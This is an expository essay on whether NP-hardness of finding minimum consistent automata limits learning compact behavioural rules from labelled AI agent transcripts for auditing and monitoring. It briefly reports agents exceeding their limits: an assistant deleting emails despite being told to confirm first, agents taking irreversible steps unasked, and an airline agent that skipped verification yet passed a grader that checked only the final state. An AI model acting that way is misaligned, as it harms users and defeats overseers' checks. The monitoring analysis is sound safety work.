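# Does the NP-hardness of finding minimum-size consistent automata limit the extraction of compact behavioural rules from labelled AI transcripts?

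## The argument from NP-hardness and its terms

Grammatical inference is the field of computer science that studies how to recover a rule from example sequences. In one of its most studied forms, the input is two finite lists of strings, one that follows an unknown rule and one that breaks it. The task is to build a deterministic finite automaton (DFA), a simple machine with a fixed number of states, that tells the two lists apart. It is easy to build a DFA that does this, but building the smallest one is NP-hard, which means roughly that no fast method works on every input unless a widely held conjecture is false.

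AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools, now produce large numbers of sequences of this kind. Each sequence records step by step what the agent did, and many are labelled good or bad. The question is whether the NP-hardness result stops anyone from finding a short, accurate rule that separates the good runs from the bad.

Such a rule would help with auditing, monitoring and explanation. An auditor who wants to know how an agent behaves now has too many logs to read, since real deployments can generate thousands a day, as *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) notes. A short rule takes a minute to read. A monitoring program can also check it while the agent is running, which is a use that *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) intends for its automata. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues,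 2026) studied an agent that breaks into test machines, and points out that an analyst can't tell from the log of one successful break-in whether the approach always works or which observations influenced the agent's actions. The rules could instead be written by hand or by machine translation, but this goes wrong often enough that *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, calls specification the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

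The idea of learning rules from behaviour is older than AI agents. Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues (2025), in *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover*, credit the term "specification mining" to a 2002 paper by Ammons, Bodík and Larus, *Mining Specifications*, and identify forerunners from the 1970s. Programmers were reluctant to write formal specifications, so Ammons and colleagues built a tool that watched working programs call a library and summarised the frequent patterns as a state machine. For network sockets, the sequence was create, bind, listen, accept, read and write, close. A programmer could inspect and correct the machine, and a verification tool could use it to find bugs. The traces had no labels, so they assumed that common behaviour is mostly correct. Earlier work had shown that their formal version of the problem has no efficient solution in general. They used a greedy learner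 that had no guarantees but, they reported, produced succinct specifications in practice.

### From transcripts to labelled traces

A *transcript* is the raw record of one run of an AI system. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines it to include outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. An automaton can't process a transcript directly, because it needs a fixed, finite alphabet of symbols and a transcript is made of arbitrary text. An *abstraction* is a function that turns each step of the transcript into a symbol, and a *trace* is the resulting sequence of symbols. (Engineers often use "trace" for the raw record too.) Cho and colleagues use a very simple abstraction. If a message carries a tool call, the symbol is the name of the tool. Otherwise, the symbol records who produced the message and what type of content it holds.

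A hypothetical agent manages someone's files and must have each deletion confirmed. A similar real case occurred in February 2026, when Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, told an AI assistant called OpenClaw to "confirm before acting" and watched it rapidly delete emails from her inbox (Fortune, 2026). She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer (Krebs on Security, 2026). *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures in work delegated to agents, counted 276 reports (4.2 percent) of agents taking consequential or hard-to-reverse steps without asking, and 81 reports of agents asking when they should have proceeded.

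Three symbols will do for the file agent:

- **c**: the user confirms
- **d**: the agent deletes
- **o**: anything else

Suppose the user asks for a tidy folder, the agent lists the contents and proposes deleting one file, the user agrees, and the agent deletes it. The trace is ooocd, where c is the user's confirmation, d is the deletion, and each o is one of the other steps. A trace is bad if some d has no c since the previous d, or since the start if there is no previous d. For example, ccdd is bad because there is no c between the two d's.

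The symbol c records that the user confirmed something but not what, so a run in which the user approves deleting one file and the agent deletes another also becomes cd. No rule over these three symbols can distinguish that run from one in which the agent deletes the approved file, however many states the rule has. Ammons and colleagues dealt with a related difficulty by cutting traces into pieces, each following a small set of related objects under standard names. One could do the same here with one trace per file. Either way, the abstraction limits what a rule can express before any learning begins.

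A *label* is the verdict attached to a trace. OpenAI's *Trace grading* describes assigning these verdicts to agents' logs, and Anthropic lists code, another model, or a person as the usual graders. The verdict depends heavily on what the grader checks. Sharma and colleagues describe an airline agent that received full marks on a benchmark because it cancelled a customer's duplicate bookings and left the database in the correct state. But it had skipped the check that the cancellations had gone through, and had mixed messages to the customer with tool calls against its instructions. A grader that checks only the final state would also pass a file agent that deleted the right file without asking. The argument from NP-hardness assumes that the labels are free of such errors.

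The *sample* is the finite set of labelled traces from which somebody hopes to learn the rule. For the file agent, let it be these eight:

- good: o, cd, ocd, cdcd
- bad: d, dd, dcd, cdd

### Automata, consistency and size

A DFA has a finite set of states, including one start state and some accepting states. Each state has exactly one arrow for each symbol, leading to a next state. The machine begins at the start state, follows the arrow for each symbol in the trace, and accepts the trace if it finishes in an accepting state; otherwise it rejects. Its current state is its only record of the symbols it has read. Under the standard definition, given in *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string* (Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara, 2026), a DFA is *consistent* with a sample if it accepts every good trace and rejects every bad one. Its *size* is its number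 of states. The *minimum consistent DFA problem* is to find a DFA of the smallest possible size that is consistent with a given sample.

A consistent DFA is always within easy reach, because one can simply memorise the sample. The *prefix tree* has one state for each distinct beginning of a trace, counting the empty beginning, which mathematicians write ε. For the eight traces it has 13 states:

```
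ε
├── o      good
│   └── oc
│       └── ocd      good
├── c
│   └── cd      good
│       ├── cdc
│       │   └── cdcd      good
│       └── cdd      bad
└── d      bad
    ├── dc
    │   └── dcd      bad
    └── dd      bad
```

Five of the states have no label, and most of the arrows that a full DFA needs are missing. The tree stays consistent however these gaps are filled. A computer can build it in one pass over the sample, and it has at most one more state than the sample has symbols. The eight traces contain 19 symbols, but the tree has fewer than 20 states because some traces share beginnings. It is worthless as a rule for the agent's behaviour, because it only repeats the eight verdicts, and its verdict on a new trace such as ocdd depends entirely on how the gaps were filled.

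Three states are enough to express the actual rule:

| State | on c | on d | on o | Verdict if the trace ends here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unconfirmed (start) | confirmed | violated | unconfirmed | good |
| confirmed | confirmed | unconfirmed | confirmed | good |
| violated | violated | violated | violated | bad |

A deletion uses up the confirmation and returns the machine to "unconfirmed". A deletion in that state leads to "violated", which the machine never leaves. The machine matches all eight labels and also classifies every other trace correctly.

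No consistent DFA is smaller. Suppose two beginnings u and v lead a DFA to the same state. Then adding the same continuation w to both must lead to the same final state, hence to the same verdict. So whenever the sample labels uw good and vw bad, or the reverse, u and v need different states. Now compare ε, c and d:

- ε and c, with the continuation d: the trace d is bad and cd is good.
- ε and d, with the continuation cd: the trace cd is good and dcd is bad.
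- c and d, with the continuation d: the trace cd is good and dd is bad.

All of these traces are in the sample, so every consistent DFA has at least three states. The table gives one with exactly three, so the minimum is three. The *approximation ratio* of a consistent DFA is its number of states divided by this minimum. The prefix tree has 13 states, so its ratio is 13/3, or about 4.3.

The beginning o shows why the general problem is hard. No continuation in the sample separates o from ε or from c, so o can share a state with either one, and someone building a small automaton has to choose. Complete knowledge of the rule would remove the choice, because every pair of beginnings would be either separable or interchangeable, but a finite sample leaves some pairs undecided. A large sample may involve thousands of such choices, each restricting the others, and a merger that looks harmless early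 on can force extra states much later.

### What NP-hardness means

As a first approximation, computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class of those whose positive answers can be checked in polynomial time, given a proposed solution. Whether a consistent automaton with at most m states exists is a problem in NP, because checking a proposed automaton against the sample takes one step per symbol, 19 in the example. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it since the question was posed in 1971, as Maier (2026) writes in *117 Agents, 457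 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP, which the field has long regarded as a warm-up for P ≠ NP, according to Aaronson (2026) in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. P ≠ NP is still open, so every statement that an NP-hard problem has no polynomial-time algorithm is conditional on it.

NP-hardness is a property of a whole problem, with its infinitely many possible inputs, and concerns how running time grows with input length. No single sample is NP-hard, including the eight traces above, which a few lines of reasoning settled. P ≠ NP would rule out an algorithm that gives the right answer on every sample and always runs in polynomial time. It would still allow an algorithm that is fast on most samples and very slow on a few unusual ones, and it leaves open how slow those cases are. The common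 gloss of "NP-hard" as "takes exponential time" relies on a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. OpenAI announced a refutation of that conjecture in October 2026, which Aaronson (2026) mentions in *Podcast about the Topic*.

### The argument

With the terms in place, the case against extracting compact rules is short:

1. Extracting a compact rule from labelled traces means solving the minimum consistent DFA problem.
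2. That problem is NP-hard, and so is finding a consistent DFA close to the minimum size.
3. Nobody can solve an NP-hard problem efficiently on the instances that arise in practice.
4. Therefore nobody can efficiently extract compact rules from labelled traces.

Premise 2 is a theorem. Gold and Angluin proved the basic result in 1978, and Chalermsook, Laekhanukit and Nanongkai (2014), in *Pre-Reduction Graph Products*, proved an approximation version that is nearly as strong as possible. If the argument fails, the fault is in the premises on either side of this one.

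Premise 1 combines several claims. It treats "compact" as meaning "smallest", or at least close to smallest in ratio. Someone auditing the file agent wants a rule that fits on a page, and might accept six states where three would do. Whether a small enough rule is easier to find than the smallest one is a separate question from the theorem.

The same premise substitutes agreement with the sample for accuracy on new traces. Even in the toy example, a machine can have the first without the second. If one arrow in the three-state machine were changed so that o led from "unconfirmed" to "confirmed", the machine would still agree with all eight labels and still have the minimum size, but it would treat any stray event as permission to delete and accept the trace od. A perfect solver for the minimum consistent DFA problem could correctly return either machine. Conversely, a rule that gets one label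 in a hundred wrong isn't consistent but might still be useful.

Premise 1 also assumes a fixed sample. Often whoever holds the transcripts can still reach the agent or the grader and ask for a verdict on od. That extra label would rule out the altered machine.

The argument also assumes that rules are automata. "No deletion until a confirmation" is closer to how people state such requirements, and temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order in time, has an operator for "until". Many of the rules that Sharma and colleagues' tool extracts from agents' instructions are also about order, such as verifying identity before changing an account or never calling one tool straight after another. Some requirements don't fit an automaton of any size. If the file agent's user could save up confirmations, so that ccdd became good and cdd stayed bad, the automaton would have to count without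 limit, which a fixed number of states can't do. A hardness result for one rule language doesn't automatically carry over to another, in either direction.

Premise 3 applies a worst-case result to agent traces. A hardness proof uses traces constructed to encode another difficult problem, such as colouring a graph. Agent traces come from a program that does similar tasks repeatedly with a limited set of tools; the alphabets in Cho and colleagues' twelve datasets range from six to 42 symbols. The argument holds only if finding a minimum-size automaton is about as hard for agent traces as for the constructed ones, and the definition of NP-hardness does not settle whether it is.

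## How hard it is to find or approximate the smallest consistent automaton

The proofs behind premise 2 are sound, but they apply to fewer cases than its wording suggests. Finding a minimum consistent DFA is NP-hard if either the alphabet or the number of states can grow without limit. If both have a fixed limit, a polynomial-time algorithm exists, although it may still be far too slow to run.

### The 1978 proofs and their repair

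An algorithm by Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin, older than Gold's 1978 proof of NP-hardness, finds a smallest consistent DFA in polynomial time when the sample labels every string up to some length. Angluin showed, also in 1978, that the problem becomes NP-hard again if even a small fraction of those strings has no label, according to Pitt and Warmuth's *The Minimum Consistent DFA Problem Cannot be Approximated within any Polynomial* (1993). The file agent's sample is far from complete, since it labels only eight of the 121 traces of at most four symbols over its alphabet.

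Finding the smallest consistent automaton is a different problem from *DFA minimisation*, which has well-known polynomial-time algorithms. In minimisation, the input is a DFA, which already accepts or rejects every possible trace, and the task is to find the smallest DFA that accepts the same traces. For the file agent, building a DFA that accepts only the good traces in the sample and then minimising it gives a DFA with six states, twice the true minimum, that rejects harmless traces such as oo. The three-state machine is smaller because it also accepts traces outside the sample. The hard part of finding the smallest consistent automaton is choosing which unlabelled traces to accept.

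Lingg, de Oliveira Oliveira and Wolf (2022) point out in *Learning from Positive and Negative Examples* that Gold's proof used a variant of *Mealy machines* rather than DFAs, and that Angluin worked with the same variant. These machines classify a string by the last arrow followed instead of the state reached, so they can need fewer states. For example, a Mealy machine needs only one state to accept exactly the strings of 0s and 1s that end in 0, with a "good" arrow for 0 and a "bad" arrow for 1, while a DFA needs two. Lingg and colleagues also found counterexamples to two later adaptations of Gold's construction to DFAs over a two-letter alphabet, one of them in de la Higuera's 2010 textbook.

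Their replacement proof starts from a logic puzzle with n true-or-false variables and m clauses. Each clause contains up to three variables and requires either that at least one of them be true or that at least one be false. Deciding whether some assignment satisfies every clause is NP-hard. The proof translates the puzzle into a labelled sample. Labels on strings of a's force the a-arrows of any consistent DFA with n + m states to form a single loop, in which m states stand for clauses and n for variables. Other labels force the b-arrow from each clause's state to lead to the state of a variable in that clause, and the b-arrow from a variable's state then shows whether the variable is true. A consistent DFA with n + m states therefore exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

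So the result people had cited for four decades is true, even for an alphabet of two letters. The two kinds of machine never differ much in size anyway, because making two copies of each state in a two-verdict Mealy machine, one per verdict, turns it into a DFA at most twice as large.

### Colouring a graph by building an automaton

A simpler proof uses graphs. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with lines, called edges, between some pairs of them. Colouring it with K colours means giving each vertex one of the K colours so that no edge has the same colour at both ends. In 1972 Karp proved that deciding whether such a colouring exists is *NP-complete*, meaning that it is NP-hard and also belongs to NP. In 2020 Chenyi Zhang published a translation from colouring to DFAs, which Dumitru and colleagues restate with a slight modification.

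The alphabet has one symbol for each vertex and one for each edge. With the vertices numbered, the sample is as follows:

1. The empty trace ε is good.
2. For each vertex, the trace consisting of that vertex's symbol alone is bad.
3. For each edge, the trace "lower-numbered end, then edge" is good, and the trace "higher-numbered end, then edge" is bad.

A triangle has vertices v1, v2 and v3 and edges e12, e13 and e23. Its sample has ten traces and 15 symbols in all:

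| Source of the traces | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| empty trace | ε | |
| vertices | | v1, v2, v3 |
| edge between 1 and 2 | v1 e12 | v2 e12 |
| edge between 1 and 3 | v1 e13 | v3 e13 |
| edge between 2 and 3 | v2 e23 | v3 e23 |

In any DFA consistent with this sample, the continuation e12 must produce a good verdict after v1 and a bad one after v2, so v1 and v2 must lead to different states, by the same reasoning that separated ε, c and d in the file agent's sample. The same is true of the two ends of every edge, so colouring each vertex by the state it leads to gives a valid colouring. These states all reject, because the vertex traces are bad, while the start state accepts, because ε is good. A DFA with K + 1 states therefore has at most K rejecting states, so the colouring uses at most K colours.

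Conversely, a colouring gives a DFA. For example, colouring vertex 1 red, vertex 2 green and vertex 3 blue gives the following machine, which agrees with all ten labels. A dash marks an arrow that no trace in the sample uses, so that arrow can lead to any state.

| State | v1 | v2 | v3 | e12 | e13 | e23 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | red | green | blue | – | – | – | good |
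| red | – | – | – | start | start | – | bad |
| green | – | – | – | green | – | start | bad |
| blue | – | – | – | – | blue | blue | bad |

A graph therefore has a colouring with K colours exactly when its sample has a consistent DFA with K + 1 states. A triangle needs three colours, so its smallest consistent DFA has four states. Removing the edge between vertices 1 and 3 removes the traces v1 e13 and v3 e13 from the sample. Both vertices can then be red, so the smallest consistent DFA has three states.

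Anyone with a fast method for the minimum consistent DFA problem could find the fewest colours needed for any graph by writing out the graph's sample, finding the smallest consistent DFA and subtracting one from its size. The sample is quick to write out because a graph with V vertices and E edges gives only 1 + V + 2E traces, each at most two symbols long. The problem is therefore hard even when every trace is short.

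### Limits on the alphabet and the number of states

Colouring is NP-complete even when K is fixed at three, so by Zhang's translation it is NP-hard to decide whether a sample has a consistent DFA with four states. Angluin told Pitt and Warmuth of a proof that two states are enough for NP-hardness, so even a tiny rule can be hard to find. The one-state case is trivial, because a one-state DFA accepts everything or rejects everything.

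With so few states, however, the alphabet has to grow with the graph. Zhang's translation needs one symbol for each vertex and each edge. The largest alphabet in Cho and colleagues' agent datasets has 42 symbols, which would be enough to encode a graph with 12 vertices and 30 edges. A computer can check all 531,441 ways of colouring 12 vertices with three colours in well under a second.

Dumitru and colleagues show that the problem remains hard with a two-letter alphabet. They write each vertex and each edge as a short string of 0s and 1s, and put a run of L zeros between the vertex and the edge. The labels are bad throughout this run until its last zero, where they turn good, so a DFA needs a chain of more than L states to count the zeros. Two vertices can share a chain only if they can share a colour. L is larger than the number of states the rest of the machine could need, so the total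 depends mainly on the number of chains. The graph can be coloured with K colours exactly when the sample has a consistent DFA with fewer than (K + 1)L states. For the triangle, L can be 25, and the smallest consistent DFA has at least 75 states and fewer than 100. In this construction, the number of states grows with the graph.

If both numbers are fixed, one can simply try every DFA. A machine with n states and k symbols has kn arrows, each with n possible destinations, and each of the n states can accept or reject. With a fixed start state, that makes n^(kn) · 2^n machines:

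| States (n) | Symbols (k) | Number of DFAs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 157,464 |
| 4 | 2 | 1,048,576 |
| 4 | 6 | about 4.5 × 10^15 |
| 10 | 20 | about 10^203 |

The file agent belongs in the first row. Testing all 157,464 machines against the sample's 19 symbols takes about three million steps, which a computer can do easily. Enumeration is already difficult for the triangle, with four states and six symbols, and it is infeasible in the last row. Removing duplicates that differ only in the names of their states hardly helps there, since it reduces the number of machines by a factor of at most 362,880.

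For any fixed n and k, though, the number of machines is constant, and the running time grows only in proportion to the sample size. An auditor who monitors a fixed set of tools and accepts only rules of at most ten states has fixed both n and k, so the auditor's problem is solvable in polynomial time and the NP-hardness theorem doesn't apply to it. Enumeration is still impractical if the constant is 10^203. But the theorem doesn't settle whether page-sized rules can be found in practice, which depends on how much better than enumeration a search can do on real samples.

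### Traces with a verdict at every step

So far each label belongs to a whole trace. A program that monitors an agent while it runs can record a verdict after every step, which gives many more labels. For the file agent, the run cdd would yield four labels: good for ε, c and cd, and bad for cdd. Such monitoring would produce a *prefix-closed* sample, meaning one that has a label for every beginning of every trace in it.

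In general, the extra labels don't make the smallest DFA easy to find, because Zhang's sample is already prefix-closed. For example, the beginnings of v1 e12 are ε and v1, and both have labels.

In that sample, verdicts can go from bad back to good, as when the bad trace v1 becomes the good trace v1 e12. It therefore does not model monitoring under a rule like the file agent's, where a violation is permanent. A small change to the labels fixes this and keeps the problem NP-hard. Let ε, all the vertex traces and all the traces "lower-numbered end, then edge" be good, and only the traces "higher-numbered end, then edge" bad. No bad trace now has a good continuation. The two ends of an edge still need different states, both now accepting. At least one state must reject, so a DFA with K + 1 states has at most K left for the vertices, which gives a colouring with K colours. Conversely, a colouring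 with K colours gives K accepting states, one of which can double as the start state, and a single rejecting state for violations. The equivalence with colouring therefore still holds.

This version can also describe an agent. Each vertex is a way of opening a task, and each edge is a tool that the agent may use after one opening but not after another. Finding the smallest DFA means sorting the openings into as few groups as possible, without grouping any two that differ in whether a tool is allowed. A real tool policy would be hard in this way only if it contained a large and irregular set of such exceptions.

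Dumitru and colleagues prove that the problem stays NP-complete when the sample consists of all the prefixes of a single binary string, so one long run can be as hard as many short ones. They join the binary traces end to end and put N zeros in front of each, with N larger than (K + 1)L. The labels on this padding force any DFA within the size limit to return to the same state each time, which acts as a reset. The triangle becomes a run of 780 labelled steps, and the question is whether 201 states are enough to fit it. Someone who has one complete log of an agent's behaviour, with each step labelled, and no way to restart the agent faces this version of the problem.

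### Settling for an automaton that is nearly smallest

An auditor rarely needs the smallest rule, so a method that always found one close to the smallest would be enough. Li and Vazirani gave the first evidence against such a method in 1987. They proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an automaton less than 9/8 times the size of the smallest. An auditor could easily accept nine states instead of eight, but later papers proved much stronger results.

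Pitt and Warmuth prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a consistent DFA with fewer than opt^k states for any constant k, where opt is the number of states in the smallest consistent DFA. With k = 3, for instance, the guarantee would allow a million states where a hundred suffice, and no polynomial-time algorithm can meet even that guarantee unless P = NP. The result holds for a two-letter alphabet.

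Pitt and Warmuth's theorem also holds when the algorithm may answer with a *nondeterministic finite automaton* (NFA), a regular expression (the patterns that programmers use for searching text) or a regular grammar. An NFA can have several arrows for the same symbol leaving a state, and accepts a trace if at least one path ends in an accepting state. The smallest NFA for a rule is sometimes far smaller than the smallest DFA, but the guarantee remains impossible. Temporal logic needs separate treatment because its formulas are not simply another notation for DFAs.

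The theorem concerns samples with growing opt. Its definition of a good approximation allows an algorithm to do arbitrarily badly on samples whose opt is below some fixed threshold. With a two-letter alphabet, the theorem could hardly cover those samples, because an algorithm can solve them in polynomial time by trying every machine up to that size. If the smallest rule for an agent has five states, the theorem doesn't limit how well an algorithm can do on that agent's traces.

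For prefix-closed samples from several runs, Dumitru and colleagues also conclude that no polynomial ratio is achievable, but their proof supports a weaker result. It uses the samples with L zeros described above. One can always colour a graph by giving every vertex its own colour, and for these samples that colouring yields a DFA with fewer than opt² states, so the proof can't show that such a size is unattainable. It does rule out smaller ratios, such as opt^(1/3), which is enough to show that a verdict at every step doesn't make approximation easy in general.

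Nobody knows whether a good approximation algorithm exists when the sample is a single run, with every prefix of one string labelled. Ueno and colleagues proved in 2013 that approximation is hard when only some of the prefixes are labelled. The construction with N zeros does not prove hardness when all of them are labelled, because the padding alone requires so many states that the lazy colouring comes within a factor of two of the minimum.

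Chalermsook and colleagues measure the ratio against the size of the sample instead of opt. Let n be the total number of symbols in a sample over two letters, and let ε now stand for a small positive constant instead of the empty trace. Pitt and Warmuth's work had given a bound of n^(1/14−ε). Chalermsook and colleagues raised it to n^(1−ε), showing that guaranteeing this ratio is NP-hard however small ε is.

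This bound can hardly be improved, because the prefix tree has at most n + 1 states and its ratio is therefore at most n + 1. No efficient algorithm can have a much better worst-case guarantee than memorising the sample. On a particular sample, though, the guaranteed ratio can be far above the actual one. For the file agent's 19 symbols, the guarantee allows a ratio of 20, but the prefix tree's actual ratio is 13/3.

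### Gap instances and particular samples

The proof uses two kinds of constructed samples. A "yes" sample has a consistent DFA with at most n^ε states, while every DFA consistent with a "no" sample has at least n^(1−ε) states. These samples are called *gap instances* because the minimum number of states never falls between the two values. Chalermsook and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to tell the two kinds apart.

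Hardness of approximation follows directly. Suppose an efficient algorithm guaranteed a ratio below n^(1−2ε). Given a "yes" sample, it would return a DFA with fewer than n^ε · n^(1−2ε) = n^(1−ε) states. No DFA consistent with a "no" sample is that small, so one could tell the two kinds of sample apart by counting the states in the algorithm's output.

If the answer may be an NFA, the proven gap is narrower, between n^ε and n^(1/2−ε) states. The square root arises because the sample in that proof has a bad trace for each edge in both directions. A graph with V vertices can have about V²/2 edges, so the sample can grow as the square of the number of vertices. For DFAs, Chalermsook and colleagues found an encoding whose size is nearly proportional to the graph's, but the argument for it fails for NFAs.

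The gap comes from graph colouring. Feige and Kilian, with a later strengthening by Zuckerman, had proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish graphs with V vertices that need at most V^ε colours from those that need at least V^(1−ε). Translating these graphs directly into samples would obscure the difference, because a DFA may need many more states than the graph needs colours. Chalermsook and colleagues therefore first multiply the graph by itself. The product of two graphs replaces each vertex of the first with a copy of the second, and wherever the first graph had an edge, it joins every vertex in one copy to every vertex in the other. The numbers of colours the two graphs need roughly multiply. If the original graph needs χ colours, then after k-fold multiplication the smallest DFA has at least about χ^k states and at most χ^(2k) · V^4. The factor V^4 doesn't grow with k, so for large k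 the size of the smallest DFA depends mainly on χ.

For a graph with 100 vertices, k = 10 and ε = 0.1, each sample in this proof has 10^21 good traces. The "yes" samples have a consistent DFA with at most 10^12 states, while the "no" samples need about 10^18. The colouring translations show that much smaller samples can also encode hard problems, but this gap appears only in samples larger than any collection of transcripts will be.

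The formula is also misleading for everyday numbers. With n = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.1, one kind of sample would have a DFA of about 4 states, and the other would need at least 250,000. A computer could easily tell them apart by trying all 1,048,576 four-state machines over two letters. Even with ε = 0.1, the small machine reaches 100 states only when the sample has 10^20 symbols.

We can therefore conclude very little from the theorem about a given corpus of agent traces. A corpus is a single sample, and its smallest DFA may well have between n^ε and n^(1−ε) states, in which case it is of neither kind covered by the theorem.

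When a fast algorithm gives an auditor only a huge automaton, the sample may have no compact rule, or the algorithm may have missed one. No efficient test can distinguish these cases on every sample, so a failed search is weak evidence that the agent's behaviour has no short description.

### What the results assume about P and NP

Fortnow wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (3 December 2026) that the field still has no good approaches to settling whether P = NP. In late November, Aaronson put his confidence that P ≠ NP at 96 percent.

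OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis has made it less certain how slow the hard cases must be. The hypothesis held that any algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of clauses with three variables each, needs time exponential in the number of variables, n. A day after OpenAI's refutation, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. That is still not polynomial time, so NP-hardness is unaffected.

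The refutation does undermine some finer results about automata. Fernau, Heggernes and Villanger studied algorithms for the minimum consistent DFA problem whose running time grows very quickly only with certain chosen quantities. For enumeration, these are the numbers of states and symbols. They found that fairly simple algorithms of this type were the best possible, but most of their proofs assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis or a stronger version of it. Those proofs no longer hold, so better algorithms may exist.

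The new 3-SAT algorithms themselves are unlikely to speed up the search for automata. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026), calculated from OpenAI's parameters that its algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. Fortnow similarly argues that even if P = NP, the algorithm for NP-complete problems might be too slow to use.

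## Size, consistency and accuracy as separate aims

Premise 1 assumes that someone who wants a compact rule wants the smallest consistent automaton. An auditor of the file agent wants a rule that is short enough to read and gives the right verdict on ungraded runs. Three quantities are relevant: the number of states, the number of disagreements with the sample, and the *accuracy*, which is the share of new traces that the rule labels correctly. The minimum consistent DFA problem requires zero disagreements and the fewest possible states, but places no condition on accuracy.

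### The smallest automaton need not be the right one

No machine with fewer than three states fits the file agent's eight traces, but 180 three-state machines do. The labels determine where c and d lead from the start state and where d leads from "confirmed". Most of the other arrows can still point to two or three states. Only one of the 180 machines classifies every possible trace correctly, so solving the NP-hard problem perfectly and picking a solution at random would almost certainly give a wrong rule.

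One of the wrong machines is the rival described earlier, which treats o as a confirmation. Adding od to the sample as a bad trace excludes it and 17 other machines, leaving 162. Adding five more traces (c, ccd and cod as good, dc and do as bad) leaves only the true rule.

### How many traces make a consistent rule accurate

An auditor usually can't choose traces that would determine the rule, and has to work with whatever runs come in. The standard theory for this case is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, which Valiant introduced in 1984. The traces come independently from some fixed probability distribution. The learner is given two small numbers, ε and δ, and with probability at least 1 − δ it must produce a rule that errs on at most a fraction ε of new traces from the same distribution. It must do this for every true rule in a given class and for every distribution. An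 efficient PAC learner does so in time polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem.

A short calculation shows how many traces are enough if the learner can find a consistent DFA with at most n states over k symbols:

1. Take any one DFA that errs on more than a share ε of traces. It agrees with m independent labels with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
2. Let |H| be the number of DFAs in the class. The probability that at least one inaccurate DFA agrees with all m labels is at most |H| · e^(−εm).
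3. This probability is at most δ whenever m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

The last line is the *Occam bound*, after Occam's preference for simple explanations, because a smaller class of rules needs fewer traces. From the earlier count of machines, |H| ≤ n^(kn) · 2^n. With ε = δ = 0.05, meaning 95 percent accuracy with 95 percent confidence, the bound gives:

| States (n) | Symbols (k) | Traces that suffice |
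|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | about 300 |
| 6 | 3 | about 790 |
| 10 | 20 | about 9,400 |
| 25 | 24 | about 39,000 |

A busy deployment produces that many traces within days or weeks, although somebody still has to label them.

The bound gives a sufficient number of traces, but fewer can be enough. Fourteen well-chosen traces singled out the file agent's rule among three-state machines. A random sample smaller than the bound can also suffice, because the bound counts every inaccurate DFA as a separate risk even when thousands of them classify nearly all traces the same way.

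The calculation holds whether or not an automaton produced the labels. If a ten-state machine fits 9,400 independent traces, the auditor can trust it to the stated degree, however the agent works internally. For a single rule chosen in advance, |H| is 1, so only 60 fresh traces without an error are needed for the same guarantee. The auditor can therefore test a candidate rule this way even when NP-hardness makes a good one difficult to find.

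The guarantee depends on the distribution staying the same. A new version of the model or a new kind of task can invalidate it. Overall accuracy can also hide the failures an auditor cares about most. Suppose the file agent deletes without asking in 2 percent of its runs, always after listing the folder. The rival machine accepts those runs, as does a one-state machine that accepts everything, so both miss every violation and are still 98 percent accurate.

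Kearns and Valiant (1994), in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, avoid this problem by measuring accuracy on good and bad examples separately and using the lower figure. The rival scores zero by that measure. An auditor can do the same by collecting good and bad traces separately, and about 310 of each are enough for an automaton with three states and three symbols.

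### Settling for a somewhat larger automaton

The Occam bound covers every consistent DFA in the class, not only the smallest, so a learner that returns six states where three would do just needs more traces. The automaton can also grow with the sample, as long as it grows more slowly. A learner that guarantees this slower growth is called an *Occam algorithm*. Building a prefix tree doesn't qualify, because the tree can gain states as fast as the sample gains symbols. Suppose an Occam algorithm guaranteed at most 3√m states from m traces over the file agent's three symbols. The bound would take effect at about 2.4 million traces, by which time the automaton could have 4,700 states. It would be accurate but too large for a person to read.

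Even this looser approach fails in the worst case for efficient learners that must output a DFA, unless NP = RP. An Occam algorithm would have to return a fairly small automaton for every sample that has a tiny one, and the approximation gap makes that NP-hard. Board and Pitt showed in 1992 that a PAC learner for DFAs that outputs DFAs would yield an Occam algorithm. Chalermsook and colleagues combined the two results to rule out an efficient learner of this kind under the same condition. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time, never wrongly answering "yes" and wrongly answering "no" at most half the time. Their result settled a question that had been open for 25 years because Pitt and Warmuth's approximation gap was too small to decide it.

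### Learners that need not output an automaton

A learner is *proper* if it must express its answer in the same form as the true rule. Dropping that requirement can make a hard problem easy. Kearns and Valiant give an example from logic. Take rules of the form "(a and b) or (c and d)", with two lists of conditions joined by a single "or". Finding an accurate rule in this form is NP-hard. But the same rule can also be written as

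(a or c) and (a or d) and (b or c) and (b or d),

and a polynomial-time algorithm can learn rules of this second form. The second form allows more rules than the first, which gives the learner more room.

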